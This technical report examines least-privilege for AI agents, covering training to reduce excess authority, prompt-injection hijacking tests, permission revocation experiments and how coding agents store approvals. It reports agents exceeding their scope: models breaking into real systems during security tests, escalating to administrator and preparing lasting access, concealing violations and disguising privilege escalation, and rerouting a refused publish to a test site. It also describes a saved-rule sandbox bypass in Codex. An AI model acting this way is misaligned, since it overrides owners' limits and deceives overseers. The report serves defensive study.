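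Agents face a similar choice when they start helpers. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a helper that had to compare two satellite images. The original model gave the helper the whole image folder and three tools for reading and searching it. A version trained to grant narrower permissions gave the helper the two images, one metadata file and one reading tool. This is one illustrative case, and it too concerns what the agent grants at the start.

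### Training a model to use less authority

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,500 tasks involving command lines and outside services. They score the authority behind every action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions:

- changing data
- running code
- reaching outside the environment
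- reading secrets
- affecting many things at once
- leaving something behind that outlasts the operation

A program called the broker estimates the scores from the command before it runs, then again from its effects, and keeps the higher value on each dimension. The score for the whole run, *z*(run), is the highest value that any action reached on each dimension. Every task also has a reviewed limit, *z*(task), which is enough authority to complete it. The excess is then

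excess = max(*z*(run) − *z*(task), 0),

calculated separately for each dimension. Suppose a task asks the agent only to read a bug report and suggest a fix, so its limit for changing data is 0. An agent that edits a file and scores 0.6 has an excess of 0.6. In a task that requires an edit and has a limit of 0.6, the same action has no excess.

In training, the model attempts each task eight times, and the method favours the attempts with the higher rewards. The main terms of the reward are

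*R* = 0.60*S* + 0.20*E* − 0.20*P* − 0.75*B* + smaller terms.

*S* is success at the task, and *E* is whether the agent gathered enough evidence for its answer. *P* is a penalty based on the excess, and *B* is the severity of any action the broker blocked. The large penalty for blocked actions discourages the model from attempting them, even though they do no damage. The smaller terms penalize looping, malformed commands and forbidden reads, and reward the agent for referring a decision to a person when it should.

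Tu and Tu then tested the model on 500 new tasks, with 2,896 attempts in all. An attempt counted as a "safe success" if the agent finished the task with enough evidence, broke none of the task's rules and used no excess authority. The safe success rate was 98.48% after training, up from 64.36% before. The rate of successful attempts that used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%.

Most of the improvement in safe success came from finishing more tasks, so it mainly reflects greater competence. The two figures for each model add up to its completion rate, which was about 69% for the untrained model and about 99% for the trained one. That difference accounts for about 30 points of the improvement, and the drop in excess authority accounts for the remaining 4. Both models received the same least-privilege instruction, so the training did more than remind the model of the rule.

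The result is also the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of test tasks, the chosen run reached 97.6% and the other two about 86%. On ToolPrivBench's default prompt, the trained model used powerful tools too early in 45.0% of tasks, almost the same as the untrained model's 45.2%. Training on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, lowered the rate to 38.05%. The model apparently learned restraint in the kind of task it practised, but much less in others. Tu and Tu conclude that such training can reduce how often a model asks for authority it doesn't need, but can't replace permission gates and sandboxes, whose guarantees hold whatever the model does.

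The authority score is the highest value in the whole run, so an agent that makes one necessary write and immediately gives up its access gets the same score as one that keeps the access until the end. The dimension for things left behind would presumably catch an agent that schedules a job to run later, but not one that stays logged in.

### Staying within a granted scope

An agent may hold a permission legitimately but use it for something the user never requested. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with GrantBox, an isolated environment that connects agents to real services instead of simulated tools. GrantBox has 122 tools, including tools for managing files, email, databases and cloud infrastructure. Agents reach them through ten MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents under a shared standard, the Model Context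 Protocol.

The researchers used a language model to write 50 hijacking cases and 100 ordinary requests, which need 5.67 tools on average. Each hijacking case is a prompt injection that tries to make the agent use its permissions for another purpose, such as copying out private data. The researchers combined every ordinary request with five hijacking cases. They did this for each of four models, once with an agent that chose each step as it went and once with an agent that wrote a plan first.

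All four models followed the planted instructions in a large majority of cases. Planning first made three of them more resistant, but not the fourth. The agents were more likely to ask for confirmation when an instruction would do obvious, irreversible damage than when it would make a small change to someone's records.

GrantBox doesn't measure whether agents release their permissions. An agent can misuse a permission without keeping it too long, for example by leaking a file while it still needs its access.

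*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a test with no attacker, in which an agent is asked to report how much disk space is free on a server. The agent's login works, but when it connects, it sees a notice telling agents to keep out. The agent connects with one tool and runs commands with another, so it sees the notice before deciding whether to act. Some runs hide the notice, and some tell the agent that the owner has authorized the check. The test examines whether an agent will leave working access unused, which is closer to release than anything in GrantBox, although the agent still keeps its login.

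### Checking whether a permission still holds

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested whether agents recheck an approval before acting on it. In 18 tasks, agents prepared a change to a record and then wrote it to a service. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on, such as the record's version.

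Each model made 36 runs with no signal of the change and 36 with a tool that reported the current status. The service did not check for authority in these runs, so any restraint had to come from the model. The table omits the Claude Fable 5 runs that Anthropic's interface refused.

| Model | Runs in which it queried the status tool after the change | Unauthorized changes, no signal | Unauthorized changes, status tool available |
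|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 36 | 25 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 of 27 | 17 of 22 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12 of 36 | 30 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6 of 36 | 34 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

When agents received a notice of the permission change instead, GPT-5.6 Sol made one unauthorized change and the two Claude models made none. So these models generally stop using a permission when told they have lost it, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked whether it still had the permission.

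Even GPT-5.6 Sol did not limit its own use of permissions in every experiment. In a second experiment, agents had to fix a bug and then publish the new code. Their instructions named a command for checking the approval. After the agents had read the approval, Santos-Grueiro revoked it without telling them. In the twelve protected runs by GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models, no agent checked again before first trying to publish. The service refused these attempts, and in eleven of the runs the agent then published to a test site for which it had separate permission.

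In both experiments, the owner ended the permission. An agent might check more often after calling a release tool itself, since that is an obvious time to check, but the figures give little reason to assume so.

### Recorded cases of keeping, returning and concealing access

Reports of incidents in 2026 describe models gaining access that nobody had meant them to have. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) recounts a cybersecurity exercise in which an internal Anthropic model couldn't reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. During part of the test, the model recognised that the cloud account it had reached was unrelated to the exercise and stopped its attack. It chose to stop using its access, but any password or token it had obtained would still have worked until someone changed it.

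The closest case to an agent keeping access involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that it happened in January 2026, also during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model found an outside party's machine and stated that it believed the party was part of the exercise. It used a password from a file to become an administrator, collected more credentials and changed settings to make the machine easier to access. It stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

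The model badly exceeded its scope, and changing the settings was a step towards lasting access, which makes this more serious than forgetting to log out. But it had never received permission for a particular subtask, and it was still pursuing its goal when the run ended, so the case doesn't show what it would have done with a legitimate permission after finishing with it.

According to the newsletter kenhuangus, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview also hid rule violations in fewer than 0.001% of interactions in internal tests. In one case, the model tried to get around a block on permissions by disguising that it was raising them. Anthropic acknowledges "active obfuscation in rare cases" by previous versions in its risk report on the model, though it does not believe the model has dangerous coherent goals.

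None of these accounts includes an agent releasing an extra permission. This is little evidence of how often it happens, because people write incident reports when something goes wrong, not when an agent simply logs out of a database.

### Why an agent's statement is weak evidence

An agent may write "I have dropped my write access to the production database" without having called any tool to drop it. If it did call one, the tool may have reported success without ending the access, as `setuid` did for Sendmail, and the agent's false statement would then be an honest mistake.

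The model's context also includes only part of the system's state. It may not show that a helper still has a connection, or that the runtime has stored an approval that outlives the task, a problem that *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines. Even an accurate statement from the model about its permissions can become outdated if the runtime later issues a new credential.

Deliberate concealment seems to be rare, but it is most likely to matter when someone needs the truth. An attacker can also control an agent's account of its actions by planting an instruction. For this reason, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, want the explanation an owner sees when an agent requests more access to come from the records of the system that issues permissions.

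An agent's statement that it has released a permission is still useful to compare with the logs. If the logs contain no call releasing it, the mismatch is itself worth investigating.

### An experiment on voluntary release

No published experiment appears to measure whether agents give up permissions they could keep. More generally, little research on long-running agents covers permissions. *Always-On Agents* surveys 435 works and finds that only 72 deal with authority at all.

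Parkinson and colleagues' proposal for elastic least privilege comes close to such an experiment. It charges the agent's budget for extra permissions until the agent releases them. In a simulated example, an agent repairing a failed software build takes write access only when it needs it, holds it for 6 minutes and uses 93 units. Requesting read and write access for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, and they leave open whether real models would respond to the charge.

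The database job would suit a real test, on a copy of the production database. The agent begins with access to the project's files only. One tool grants write access on request, another releases it, and a third lists the permissions that still work. The access has no expiry, and the runtime doesn't remove it when the schema change is finished, so that only the agent can end it. The documentation work follows, which gives the agent 56 minutes in which to act. The researchers then take these counts from the logs of the tools and the database:

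| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Release rate | Of the runs in which the agent obtained access and the schema change passed its test, the share in which it then called the release tool |
| Delay | The minutes and the number of tool calls between the passed test and the release |
| Check rate | Of the runs that released, the share in which the agent then listed its permissions or attempted a harmless write |
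| Completion | The share of all runs that finished both the schema change and the documentation |

If an agent never releases its access, there is no release delay to measure, but leaving those runs out would make the model look better than it is. Suppose that the agent releases the access after 1 minute in five of ten runs and keeps it for all 56 minutes in the other five. The average delay in the runs where it released access is 1 minute, but the average time it held unneeded access across all ten runs is 28.5 minutes. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a similar measure, "authority-time", which adds up the extra authority an agent holds over the whole task.

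The wording of the prompt needs to vary across groups of agents. One group would receive no advice about permissions, another a general instruction to use the least privilege, and a third an explicit order to release access when finished. If only the third group released access at a high rate, that would show that the model follows orders, but not that it releases access unprompted. A fourth group could see a running cost for the access, as in the elastic proposal.

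Some jobs should need a second database change straight after the first. Otherwise a model that calls the release tool after every successful command would get a perfect score without judging when the work is over. The researchers should also give some agents an unrelated tidying tool in place of the release tool, to see whether they call whatever is available at the end of a step. Small additions can change a model's behaviour. When Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues labelled tools with their response times, which have nothing to do with privilege, DeepSeek-v3.2's rate of using powerful tools too early rose from 18.6% to 30.7%.

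In a random share of runs, the release tool should report success but leave the access working. An agent that checks would find this, and the researchers could see whether it tries the release again, tells the user or carries on with the documentation.

The experiment would need several hundred runs for each prompt. The study of tool labels used 100 tasks, so its margin of error was about 9 percentage points either way, too wide to detect a modest effect. Even if no agent released its access in 300 runs, the true rate could be about 1%.

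## Finding out which approvals an agent still holds after a subtask

An approval can remain in force even if the model releases every permission at the right moment, because the runtime keeps the user's approvals in its own files. Suppose that at minute 2 of the database job, the agent asks to run `psql`, a program that sends commands to a PostgreSQL database, and the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again". The agent finishes the schema change at minute 4, but the approval stays saved, so the agent can run `psql` again without asking at minute 40 or next month.

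Once an approval is saved, the agent no longer asks the question that would have let the user say no. To know what the agent can still do, you have to find the saved approvals and work out what they cover.

### How an answer becomes a rule

When a model requests a command, the runtime can only compare it with a stored pattern, which may be much broader than the command the user saw. The runtime can't check what the user intended when approving that command.

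*When Consent Outlives Context* describes how this happens in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. Suppose a user permanently approves `chmod 644 note.txt`, which changes who may read and write one file. Gemini CLI takes only the first word of the command and stores a rule that allows any `chmod` command. The agent then doesn't have to ask before running `chmod -R 777 .`, which lets every account on the machine change everything in the current folder.

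Google's *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)* lists the option "Allow for all future sessions" as off by default, so the user must first turn it on. It also lists a separate setting that removes the "Always allow" choices.

GitHub's Copilot CLI can widen an approval in the same way, though only for a session. GitHub warns that if a user allows `rm ./this-file.txt` for the rest of the session, Copilot can run any `rm` command in that time, including one that deletes the whole folder.

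The arguments are only part of what gets lost. In OpenAI's Codex, a stored approval can look like this:

`prefix_rule(pattern=["python3"], decision="allow")`

The rule allows any command that begins with `python3`. It records the beginning of the command but not the task, the project or the reason for the approval. Someone who opens the file six months later can't tell whether the user meant to allow one test script or every Python program on the machine.

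OpenAI's *Rules* describes an optional `justification` field for the reason behind a rule. Codex may show this reason when it asks for approval or rejects a command. A user can add a note there by hand, such as "for the orders table, delete after the schema change". The note would help a person reading the file, but Codex would not delete the rule after the change.

Gemini CLI keeps a little more of an approval's context. It has four modes, from a read-only planning mode, the strictest, to one that approves everything. According to Google's *Policy engine*, a permanent approval covers the mode in which the user gave it and every more permissive mode. An approval given in automatic editing mode therefore doesn't carry over to the stricter default mode, but one given in planning mode covers all four.

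Even a rule that stores the whole command can later permit something new. `npm test` runs whatever tests the project contains, so the rule also allows tests that were changed after the user approved the command.

Storing approvals is still useful. An agent may run the tests fifty times in an hour, and a user who has to approve each run will probably stop reading the requests. An agent that runs on a schedule, with no user present, depends on approvals that someone gave earlier.

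### What eight coding agents store

Product documentation doesn't always explain how a runtime matches a new command against an old approval, so the researchers read the source code of eight agents: Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose, OpenCode, Cline, Continue, OpenHands and Aider. Six of the releases came out in August or September 2026, Continue's in June 2026 and Aider's in August 2025.

For each agent, they worked backwards:

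1. They found the place in the code where the runtime decides whether to ask the user.
2. They followed the data behind that decision back through the program. If it came from a saved file, they found the code that writes the file and continued from there.
3. They labelled each detail of the approved action, such as the tool, the command, its arguments, the project and the session, and checked which details reached the file. A detail that the program drops before saving can't limit the rule later.
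4. They tested the result on the agent's own approval code. After creating an approval in the normal way, they changed one detail of the action at a time and recorded whether the agent would ask again.

They separately tested how long approvals lasted by repeating a matching action in a later task, in a new session and after a restart, as far as each product allowed. They also tried an action that nobody had approved. If that had gone through, the agent's approval prompts would have been off, and the other results could not have shown whether an approval still held.

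| Agent | What it keeps | What a later action must match |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | A rule that allows | The beginning of the command |
| Gemini CLI | A rule that allows | The program's name |
| Goose | A rule that allows | The tool's name |
| OpenCode | A rule that allows | The exact command |
| Cline | A setting | A type of capability |
| Continue | A setting | A tool |
| OpenHands | An approval within one conversation | No stored rule to match |
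| Aider | A rule that refuses | The question it asked before |

Goose has the broadest rules of the first four. When a user permanently approves one command, Goose adds an entry for `shell` to `permission.yaml` and can then run any shell command without asking. For the database job, the user would be asked about one `psql` command, but permanently approving it would also allow Goose to delete files and install software.

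The rules in Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose carry over to later sessions. Codex keeps them in the user's configuration folder, so an approval from one project also applies in the next. OpenCode limits its rules to the project. OpenHands keeps an approval only for the conversation. Aider stores only refusals, which can't let an action through.

In Codex, a command that matches a saved approval runs without a prompt and outside the sandbox, which normally restricts the files a command can change. The researchers tried to write a harmless file outside the project folder. The sandbox blocked the write, but the mode that Codex selects after matching a saved rule allowed it. They tested the rule and the write separately, and did not record a full session in which a model did both. They reported the issue to OpenAI before publication.

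### How fast approvals build up

One saved rule may not matter much, but an agent that works on the same machine for months collects many. *When Consent Outlives Context* measures the effect with what it calls conditional history exposure. This is the share of actions that would need approval in a fresh installation but go through silently after *h* earlier tasks:

exposure(*h*) = Pr(allowed after *h* tasks | not allowed in a fresh state)

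The condition after the bar excludes actions that never need approval, such as listing a folder. Suppose an agent is about to take 100 actions, 20 of which never need approval. If earlier approvals now let 67 of the other 80 through, the exposure is 67/80, or about 0.84.

The researchers took both the earlier tasks and the later actions from Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic command-line tasks for agents, and kept the two groups separate. They tested the four agents that store rules for allowing actions.

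- **Goose** reached 1.00 after a single task. A rule for the whole shell tool covers everything that an agent does on the command line, so there was nothing left to ask about.
- **Gemini CLI** rose from 0.12 after one task to 0.44 after two and 0.84 after 64.
- **Codex** reached only 0.12 after 64 tasks.
- **OpenCode** reached 0.11 after 64 tasks.

Codex and OpenCode let through nearly the same amount of later work, even though OpenCode requires the exact command to match and Codex only its beginning. That amount also depends on how often the later work repeats the earlier work. Both figures might be higher on a single project, where an agent runs the same few commands every day, than on a varied set of test jobs.

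Exposure counts every question the agent no longer asks, whether or not the user would have wanted it. Most people who approve `npm test` are glad not to be asked again, but those silent runs still count. Exposure can also be low when a remaining approval is dangerous. If the only approval left over from 64 tasks is for `psql` on the production database, exposure will be close to zero, but the agent can still delete the orders table without asking.

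The figures also reflect approvals that lasted. Someone who usually answers "yes, this once" would build up far fewer of these, as would anyone who leaves Gemini CLI's permanent option off.

### Saved approvals and prompt injection

The same researchers tested whether saved approvals make later prompt injections more likely to succeed. They used 508 cases from AgentDojo, a standard collection of simulated attacks on agents, with six language models. Each case ran once with no earlier approvals and again with approvals left over from up to 64 ordinary tasks. They chose those tasks in advance, without checking whether the approvals would help the attack.

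When approvals covered a whole tool, the attacks succeeded 11.4% to 35.1% of the time for four of the models after 64 tasks. The success rate stayed at 0.4% for Llama-3.3-70B and zero for Claude Sonnet 5 because they hardly ever attempted the harmful action.

Success requires three things: the model attempts the action, the runtime lets it through without a question, and the action has the intended effect. The rate is the product of the three. For GPT-4.1, it developed like this:

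| Earlier tasks | Model attempts the action | Runtime lets it through | Action has its effect | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 0% | – | 0% |
| 1 | 39.3% | 17.3% | 78.0% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 39.9% | 67.0% | 65.5% | 17.5% |
| 64 | 40.8% | 99.5% | 68.7% | 27.9% |

GPT-4.1 attempted the harmful action about as often after 64 tasks as after none, but the second column of percentages shows that more of its attempts went through as the list of approvals grew. The model doesn't see that list, so a longer one gives it no reason to behave worse.

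The zero in the first row depends on the runtime withholding every action that called for a new approval, as if the user always said no. Real users sometimes approve harmful requests, especially if they are tired of questions, so attacks would sometimes succeed even in a fresh state. The increase due to saved approvals would then be smaller than 27.9 points.

Narrower rules helped a great deal. For the four affected models, the researchers kept the 64 earlier tasks the same and changed only how the runtime stored the approvals:

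| What an approval covers | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| The whole tool | 11.4% to 35.1% |
| The tool within one area, such as one email domain | 1.6% to 11.6% |
| The tool on one exact resource, such as one recipient | 1.2% to 3.9% |
| Only what the current task needs | 0% |

An approval for one exact resource lasts beyond the task, so it can still let an attack through when a later task involves the same recipient or file for a different purpose.

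The zero in the last row comes partly from the test's design. In every AgentDojo case, the planted goal lies outside the user's current task, so a rule that permits only what the task needs was bound to block it. The researchers obtained this figure with a partial version of PAuth, a system that ties approvals to tasks. Progent, which has a language model write a policy for each task, allowed at most 0.9%. An attack that misuses a permission the task needs would be a harder test for both. Limiting approvals to one task also makes the user answer the same questions again in the next task, which saved approvals are meant to prevent.

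Saved approvals also raised the success rate in 55 further cases run on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose themselves rather than in a simulation, by an average of 24.9 percentage points. Goose, which has the broadest rules, did worst overall, and Codex had only limited increases.

### Where three products keep their approvals

The eight-agent study doesn't cover Claude Code or Copilot CLI, but both have detailed documentation. The table compares them with Codex.

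| | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | `.claude/settings.local.json` in the repository | `~/.codex/rules/default.rules` | `~/.copilot/permissions-config.json` |
| Where a saved approval applies | The whole repository | All of the user's projects | The repository, or the folder if there is no repository |
| How long it lasts | Commands: until someone deletes the rule. File edits: until the session ends | Until someone deletes the rule | Saved approvals: until someone deletes them. Session approvals: until the session ends |
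| How to list it | `/permissions` | Open the file | Open the file |
| How to delete it | `/permissions` | Edit the file and restart | `/reset-allowed-tools`, or edit the file |

**Claude Code** shows the user the pattern before saving it. When the agent wants to run `npm test`, one answer is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where the star stands for any further text. Anthropic says Claude Code offers a lasting approval only if the prompt can show everything it would allow. This makes a broad rule easier to notice for a user who reads the line. If the user approves several commands joined together, one click can save up to five rules.

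A table in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, an earlier version of the documentation, gives the scope of a saved command approval as the "project directory". The newer version specifies that the rule covers sessions in any subfolder of the repository and in its worktrees, which are extra working copies of the same repository. Old approvals therefore still apply when a developer opens a worktree to isolate risky work.

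The `/permissions` command lists every rule with the file it comes from. A user can open it while the agent is working, and deleting a rule takes effect from the agent's next tool call. In the database job, the user could remove the `psql` rule at minute 4 without interrupting the agent's work on the documentation. Telling the agent in the chat to stop using `psql` would leave the rule in place.

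Deleting the saved approval is cleaner, but a user can also leave it in place and add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before running the command. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a new ask rule for `psql` would override the saved approval. But the new rule matches the command's text, so it could miss the same program started another way, such as by its full path. Whether that command then runs depends on the other rules.

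OpenAI describes no command for listing or deleting **Codex** rules, so the user has to edit the rules file. To test the rules, the user can run `codex execpolicy check` with a rules file and a command such as `psql -f reset.sql`. It reports the decision and the matching rules without running the command being tested. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest.

Codex reads its rules when it starts, so a session that is already open will presumably keep using a deleted rule until the user restarts it. Rules may also exist in more than one place, because Codex reads the `rules` folder of every active configuration layer, including those a company sets for its team and those in a project the user has marked as trusted.

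**Copilot CLI** saves an approval for a repository if the user picks "don't ask again in this repo". According to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, a permanently approved web domain is instead saved in a separate file, `settings.json`, and applies in every session, wherever the user is working.

The command `/reset-allowed-tools` clears the session's approvals and the saved tool approvals for the current location, including any that the rest of the job still needs. It also restores any permissions the user set when starting the program. To clear saved approvals for other repositories, the user has to edit the file. GitHub doesn't list approved web domains among what the command clears, so it is safer to check those separately.

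Gemini CLI resembles Codex here. It stores a user's policies in `~/.gemini/policies`, and a known bug currently prevents workspace policies from taking effect, so a saved approval probably applies to every project.

None of these formats seems to offer an expiry time. OpenAI's rules have fields for a pattern, a decision, a reason and some test examples. Google's have many more, such as the tool, the mode and the name of a helper agent, but none for time. A user who wants an approval to last for 15 minutes has to remember to delete it.

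Ending every approval with the session would keep approvals from accumulating over a long period. GitLab's coding assistant, Duo, has worked this way so far. GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* proposes saving approvals to disk so that users don't have to grant them again each session, but GitLab has put that work on hold. A session is still too long for an approval that only one subtask needs. The agent edits the documentation in the same session in which it changed the database, so an approval that ends with the session lasts for the remaining 56 minutes.

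### How much attention removal gets

*Always-On Agents*, the survey mentioned earlier, treats permissions and credentials as part of an agent's lasting state, alongside its memories and unfinished tasks. The survey traces this state from when an agent records it through its correction, deletion and reversal, and finds that researchers have focused more on storing and retrieving state than on governing it, repairing it or giving it up.

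The survey doesn't count works on revocation separately, and it describes its collection as a map of the field rather than a full census. Still, it suggests why a user can find plenty of research on what an agent should remember but very little on when it should lose an approval. One property the survey says agents should preserve is "deletion propagation", meaning that a deletion should also reach the copies. For approvals, this would mean that when a user deletes a rule, a helper agent that had already received the parent's permissions would lose that approval too.

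Companies report a similar gap, although the evidence comes from a firm with something to sell. Delinea, which makes software for controlling access to company systems, surveyed IT and security leaders for its 2026 report. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* gives the main results:

- 42% said that their organisation had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended.
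- 36% said that they could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who had authorised it.
- About 51% of organisations checked AI access against their policy in real time.

Help Net Security doesn't give the number of people surveyed, and Delinea benefits if readers find the results worrying, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. They also describe what managers believe about their systems, which nobody checked. The survey asked about the end of a session, so organisations that remove access automatically may still leave it in place between subtasks.

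Among organisations that don't remove access automatically, some revoke it on a schedule, some wait for an audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tool. Leftover access is harder to clean up at an audit, because an auditor has no basis for deciding whether to delete a rule with no recorded author or purpose.

### Taking an inventory

The runtime doesn't record which subtask an approval belonged to, so the easiest way to find out is to compare the list of approvals from before the subtask with the list from after it.

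1. **Before the subtask, note the product's version and copy its approval files.** The version matters because makers change how approvals work. In Claude Code, the copy should include the per-project approvals in `~/.claude.json`. Anthropic says that this file also holds the user's login session, so the copy should stay private or leave that part out.
2. **During the subtask, write down each lasting approval with its purpose.** One line is enough, such as "`psql`, to add the column to the orders table". Nobody can reliably reconstruct this from the rule later. In Codex, the user can put it in the `justification` field.
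3. **After the subtask, list the approvals again from the runtime's own files or commands.** The agent can help to find the files, but the user should read them.
4. **Look for approvals that the files don't show.** In Claude Code, permission to edit files lasts for the session and isn't saved. Copilot CLI also has session approvals. It asks again when the user resumes a session, so closing and resuming it is one way to clear them without losing the conversation.
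5. **Check how the user started the agent.** Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI all have modes that skip most or all of the questions. In such a mode, an empty list of approvals doesn't mean that the agent has to ask.
6. **For each new rule, work out the broadest command that it allows.** For a rule that ends in a star or contains only a program's name, this is usually far more than the command that the user approved. In Codex, `codex execpolicy check` can test particular examples.
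7. **Delete what the rest of the job doesn't need, then list the approvals once more.** Restart Codex, and close any other session that began before the deletion.

In the database job, a user of Claude Code might end up with this list at minute 4:

| Approval | Where it applies | Purpose | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Bash(npm test *)` | The repository, all sessions | Running the tests, from an earlier job | Keep |
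| `Bash(psql *)` | The repository, all sessions | Adding the column to the orders table | Delete |
| Editing files | This session | Writing the documentation | Keep |

The second row is the residual authority. It allows any `psql` command, on any database the agent can log in to, in any later session in the repository. It shows up in the comparison because it wasn't in the first copy. If the user had approved `psql` for an earlier job, the rule would be in both copies and the comparison would miss it. The first time users take inventory on a machine, they should therefore review every existing rule and delete any that nobody can explain. If they delete one by mistake, the agent will ask for approval again the next time it needs the command.

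Restoring a backup can also bring back a deleted rule. Claude Code keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files, so a user who restores one to repair another setting may also restore the `psql` rule.

The inventory covers only approvals, not open connections or credentials. After the user deletes the rule, the agent would have to ask before starting `psql` again, but a script it had already started could still start `psql` without approval.

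## Deciding which event ends a permission

The user has to notice that the schema change has finished to delete the `psql` rule at minute 4. A system can end the permission without the user's help, but someone must first decide which event will end it. That event could be a fixed time, a number of uses, the end of the session, the end of the subtask or a person's decision. Agent software rarely offers this choice. *Always-On Agents* found mechanisms that grant and check permissions, but almost none that revoke them during a run or let them expire.

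All five endings can work when a subtask goes to plan. The table shows what happens to the agent's write access to the orders table when something goes wrong.

| Ending | The subtask runs long | The subtask fails | The subtask resumes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | Access may end halfway through the change | Access lasts until the set time | Access has probably expired, unless the limit was generous |
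| Number of uses | The agent may run out of uses | Unused permissions stay available | Leftover uses still work |
| End of the session | Access lasts long enough | Access lasts for the rest of the session | It depends on what the product restores |
| End of the subtask | Access lasts long enough | Access remains unless failure also counts as an end | The agent needs a fresh grant |
| A person's decision | Access lasts if the person waits | Access remains until the person notices | Access may still be there from last time |

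### Time limits and use limits

A time limit works even if the agent has crashed and the user is asleep, so it makes a good backstop. But a limit that is too short can do damage. If the agent adds the column in one command and fills it in for existing orders with another, and access expires between the two, the table is left half finished.

The length of the limit can also determine how quickly a withdrawal takes effect. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro considers a service that stores data and a separate service that manages approvals. The approval service issues a pass for one exact change, and the data service accepts it once. If the owner withdraws the approval after the pass has gone out, the pass still works until it expires. The longest possible gap between issue and use is

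*τ* + 2*ε*,

where *τ* is the lifetime of the pass and *ε* is the most that either service's clock can be wrong. With a lifetime of 30 seconds and clocks accurate to 1 second, the data service could accept the pass up to 32 seconds after its issue. A shorter lifetime narrows this gap, but more passes will expire unused when the services are busy.

A use limit ends a permission after a set number of actions, however long that takes. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a confirmation that shows the user the tool's name, its complete arguments and the consequences, such as a charge or refund. The user must reply with exactly the word CONFIRM, which permits one execution of that action. A use limit suits a payment better than a schema change, in which the agent may need to inspect the table, add the column, fill it in and correct a mistake. The user would have to confirm each command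 or guess in advance how many the agent will need.

Counting becomes harder when several agents share a limit. If a job allows one purchase and the agent gives two helpers a limit of one purchase each, they can buy two items. Zhou and Zhang recommend that the system check the remaining quantity and reserve part of it in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't both claim the last item.

It may also be unclear whether the agent has used its permission. Suppose the connection breaks just after the agent sends the command to add the column. If the system counts the use but the command never arrived, the agent can't finish. If it doesn't count the use, the agent may make the change twice. Zhou and Zhang want the system to record the request, its unknown outcome and the authorization behind it, so that later decisions can allow for effects that may already have occurred. The system could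 then check whether the column exists before it permits another attempt.

Neither limit helps if the approved action changes after approval. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about approval flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In five, the approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed. One of the products, OpenClaw, ran an approved script after someone had rewritten it. In another case, OpenClaw carried out a queued action even though the policy had become stricter since the approval. An approval should therefore also end when something it depends on changes, even if it has time and uses left.

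### Sessions, people and subtasks

The runtime can easily detect the end of a session, but that end may not be final. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves conversations continuously, and the user can resume one after leaving the program. Resuming a session by its ID from a terminal usually restores its permission mode, the setting that controls which actions need approval, but picking the same conversation from the list shown at launch usually applies the mode that a new session would have.

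Resuming a session also restores its unexpired scheduled tasks, but not access to folders the user added partway through. Anthropic's list of what is restored doesn't include approvals to edit files, so the agent will presumably have to ask for those again. Closing the program is therefore a poor way to end one particular permission.

A person can end a permission for reasons that no rule anticipated, such as a call from the warehouse that orders have stopped arriving. But people forget, and nobody may be available when an agent finishes its schema change at night. Revoking a permission also has no effect on a running job if the system checked it only at the start. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends checking again at every privileged action, especially after a delay, a retry or a handoff to another agent. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization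 Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, likewise favour deciding on each action separately over granting broad trust in advance. Such checks let a revocation take effect before the next action, though they don't determine when a permission should end.

The end of the subtask is the event that best matches the permission's purpose. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which introduces PAuth, treats the user's stated task as the authorization and aims to leave no permission behind after the agent has carried it out. One of its examples, "transfer $100 from my account to Bob", has an obvious end. Programming work rarely ends so clearly, because an agent may edit a file, see a test fail and edit the file again. Someone must therefore choose a closing event, which is an observable event that ends the grant.

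### A contract with closing events

Santos-Grueiro's June 2026 paper on lingering authority describes PORTICO, a system he built around such events. PORTICO is a reference monitor that sits between a coding agent's model and its tools. Every tool call must pass through it, and it allows or refuses each one.

Before the agent starts, someone writes a task contract. In the paper's main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout (a limit on how long a program waits) to a piece of software. The setting already exists in `src/api.py`, and the agent must carry it over into `src/serialization.py`, a file it will need for only part of the job. The contract covers four things:

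- The agent may read and edit `src/api.py` and its test file from the start, and may run the test.
- On request, the agent may receive permission to read and edit `src/serialization.py` and to read that file's test.
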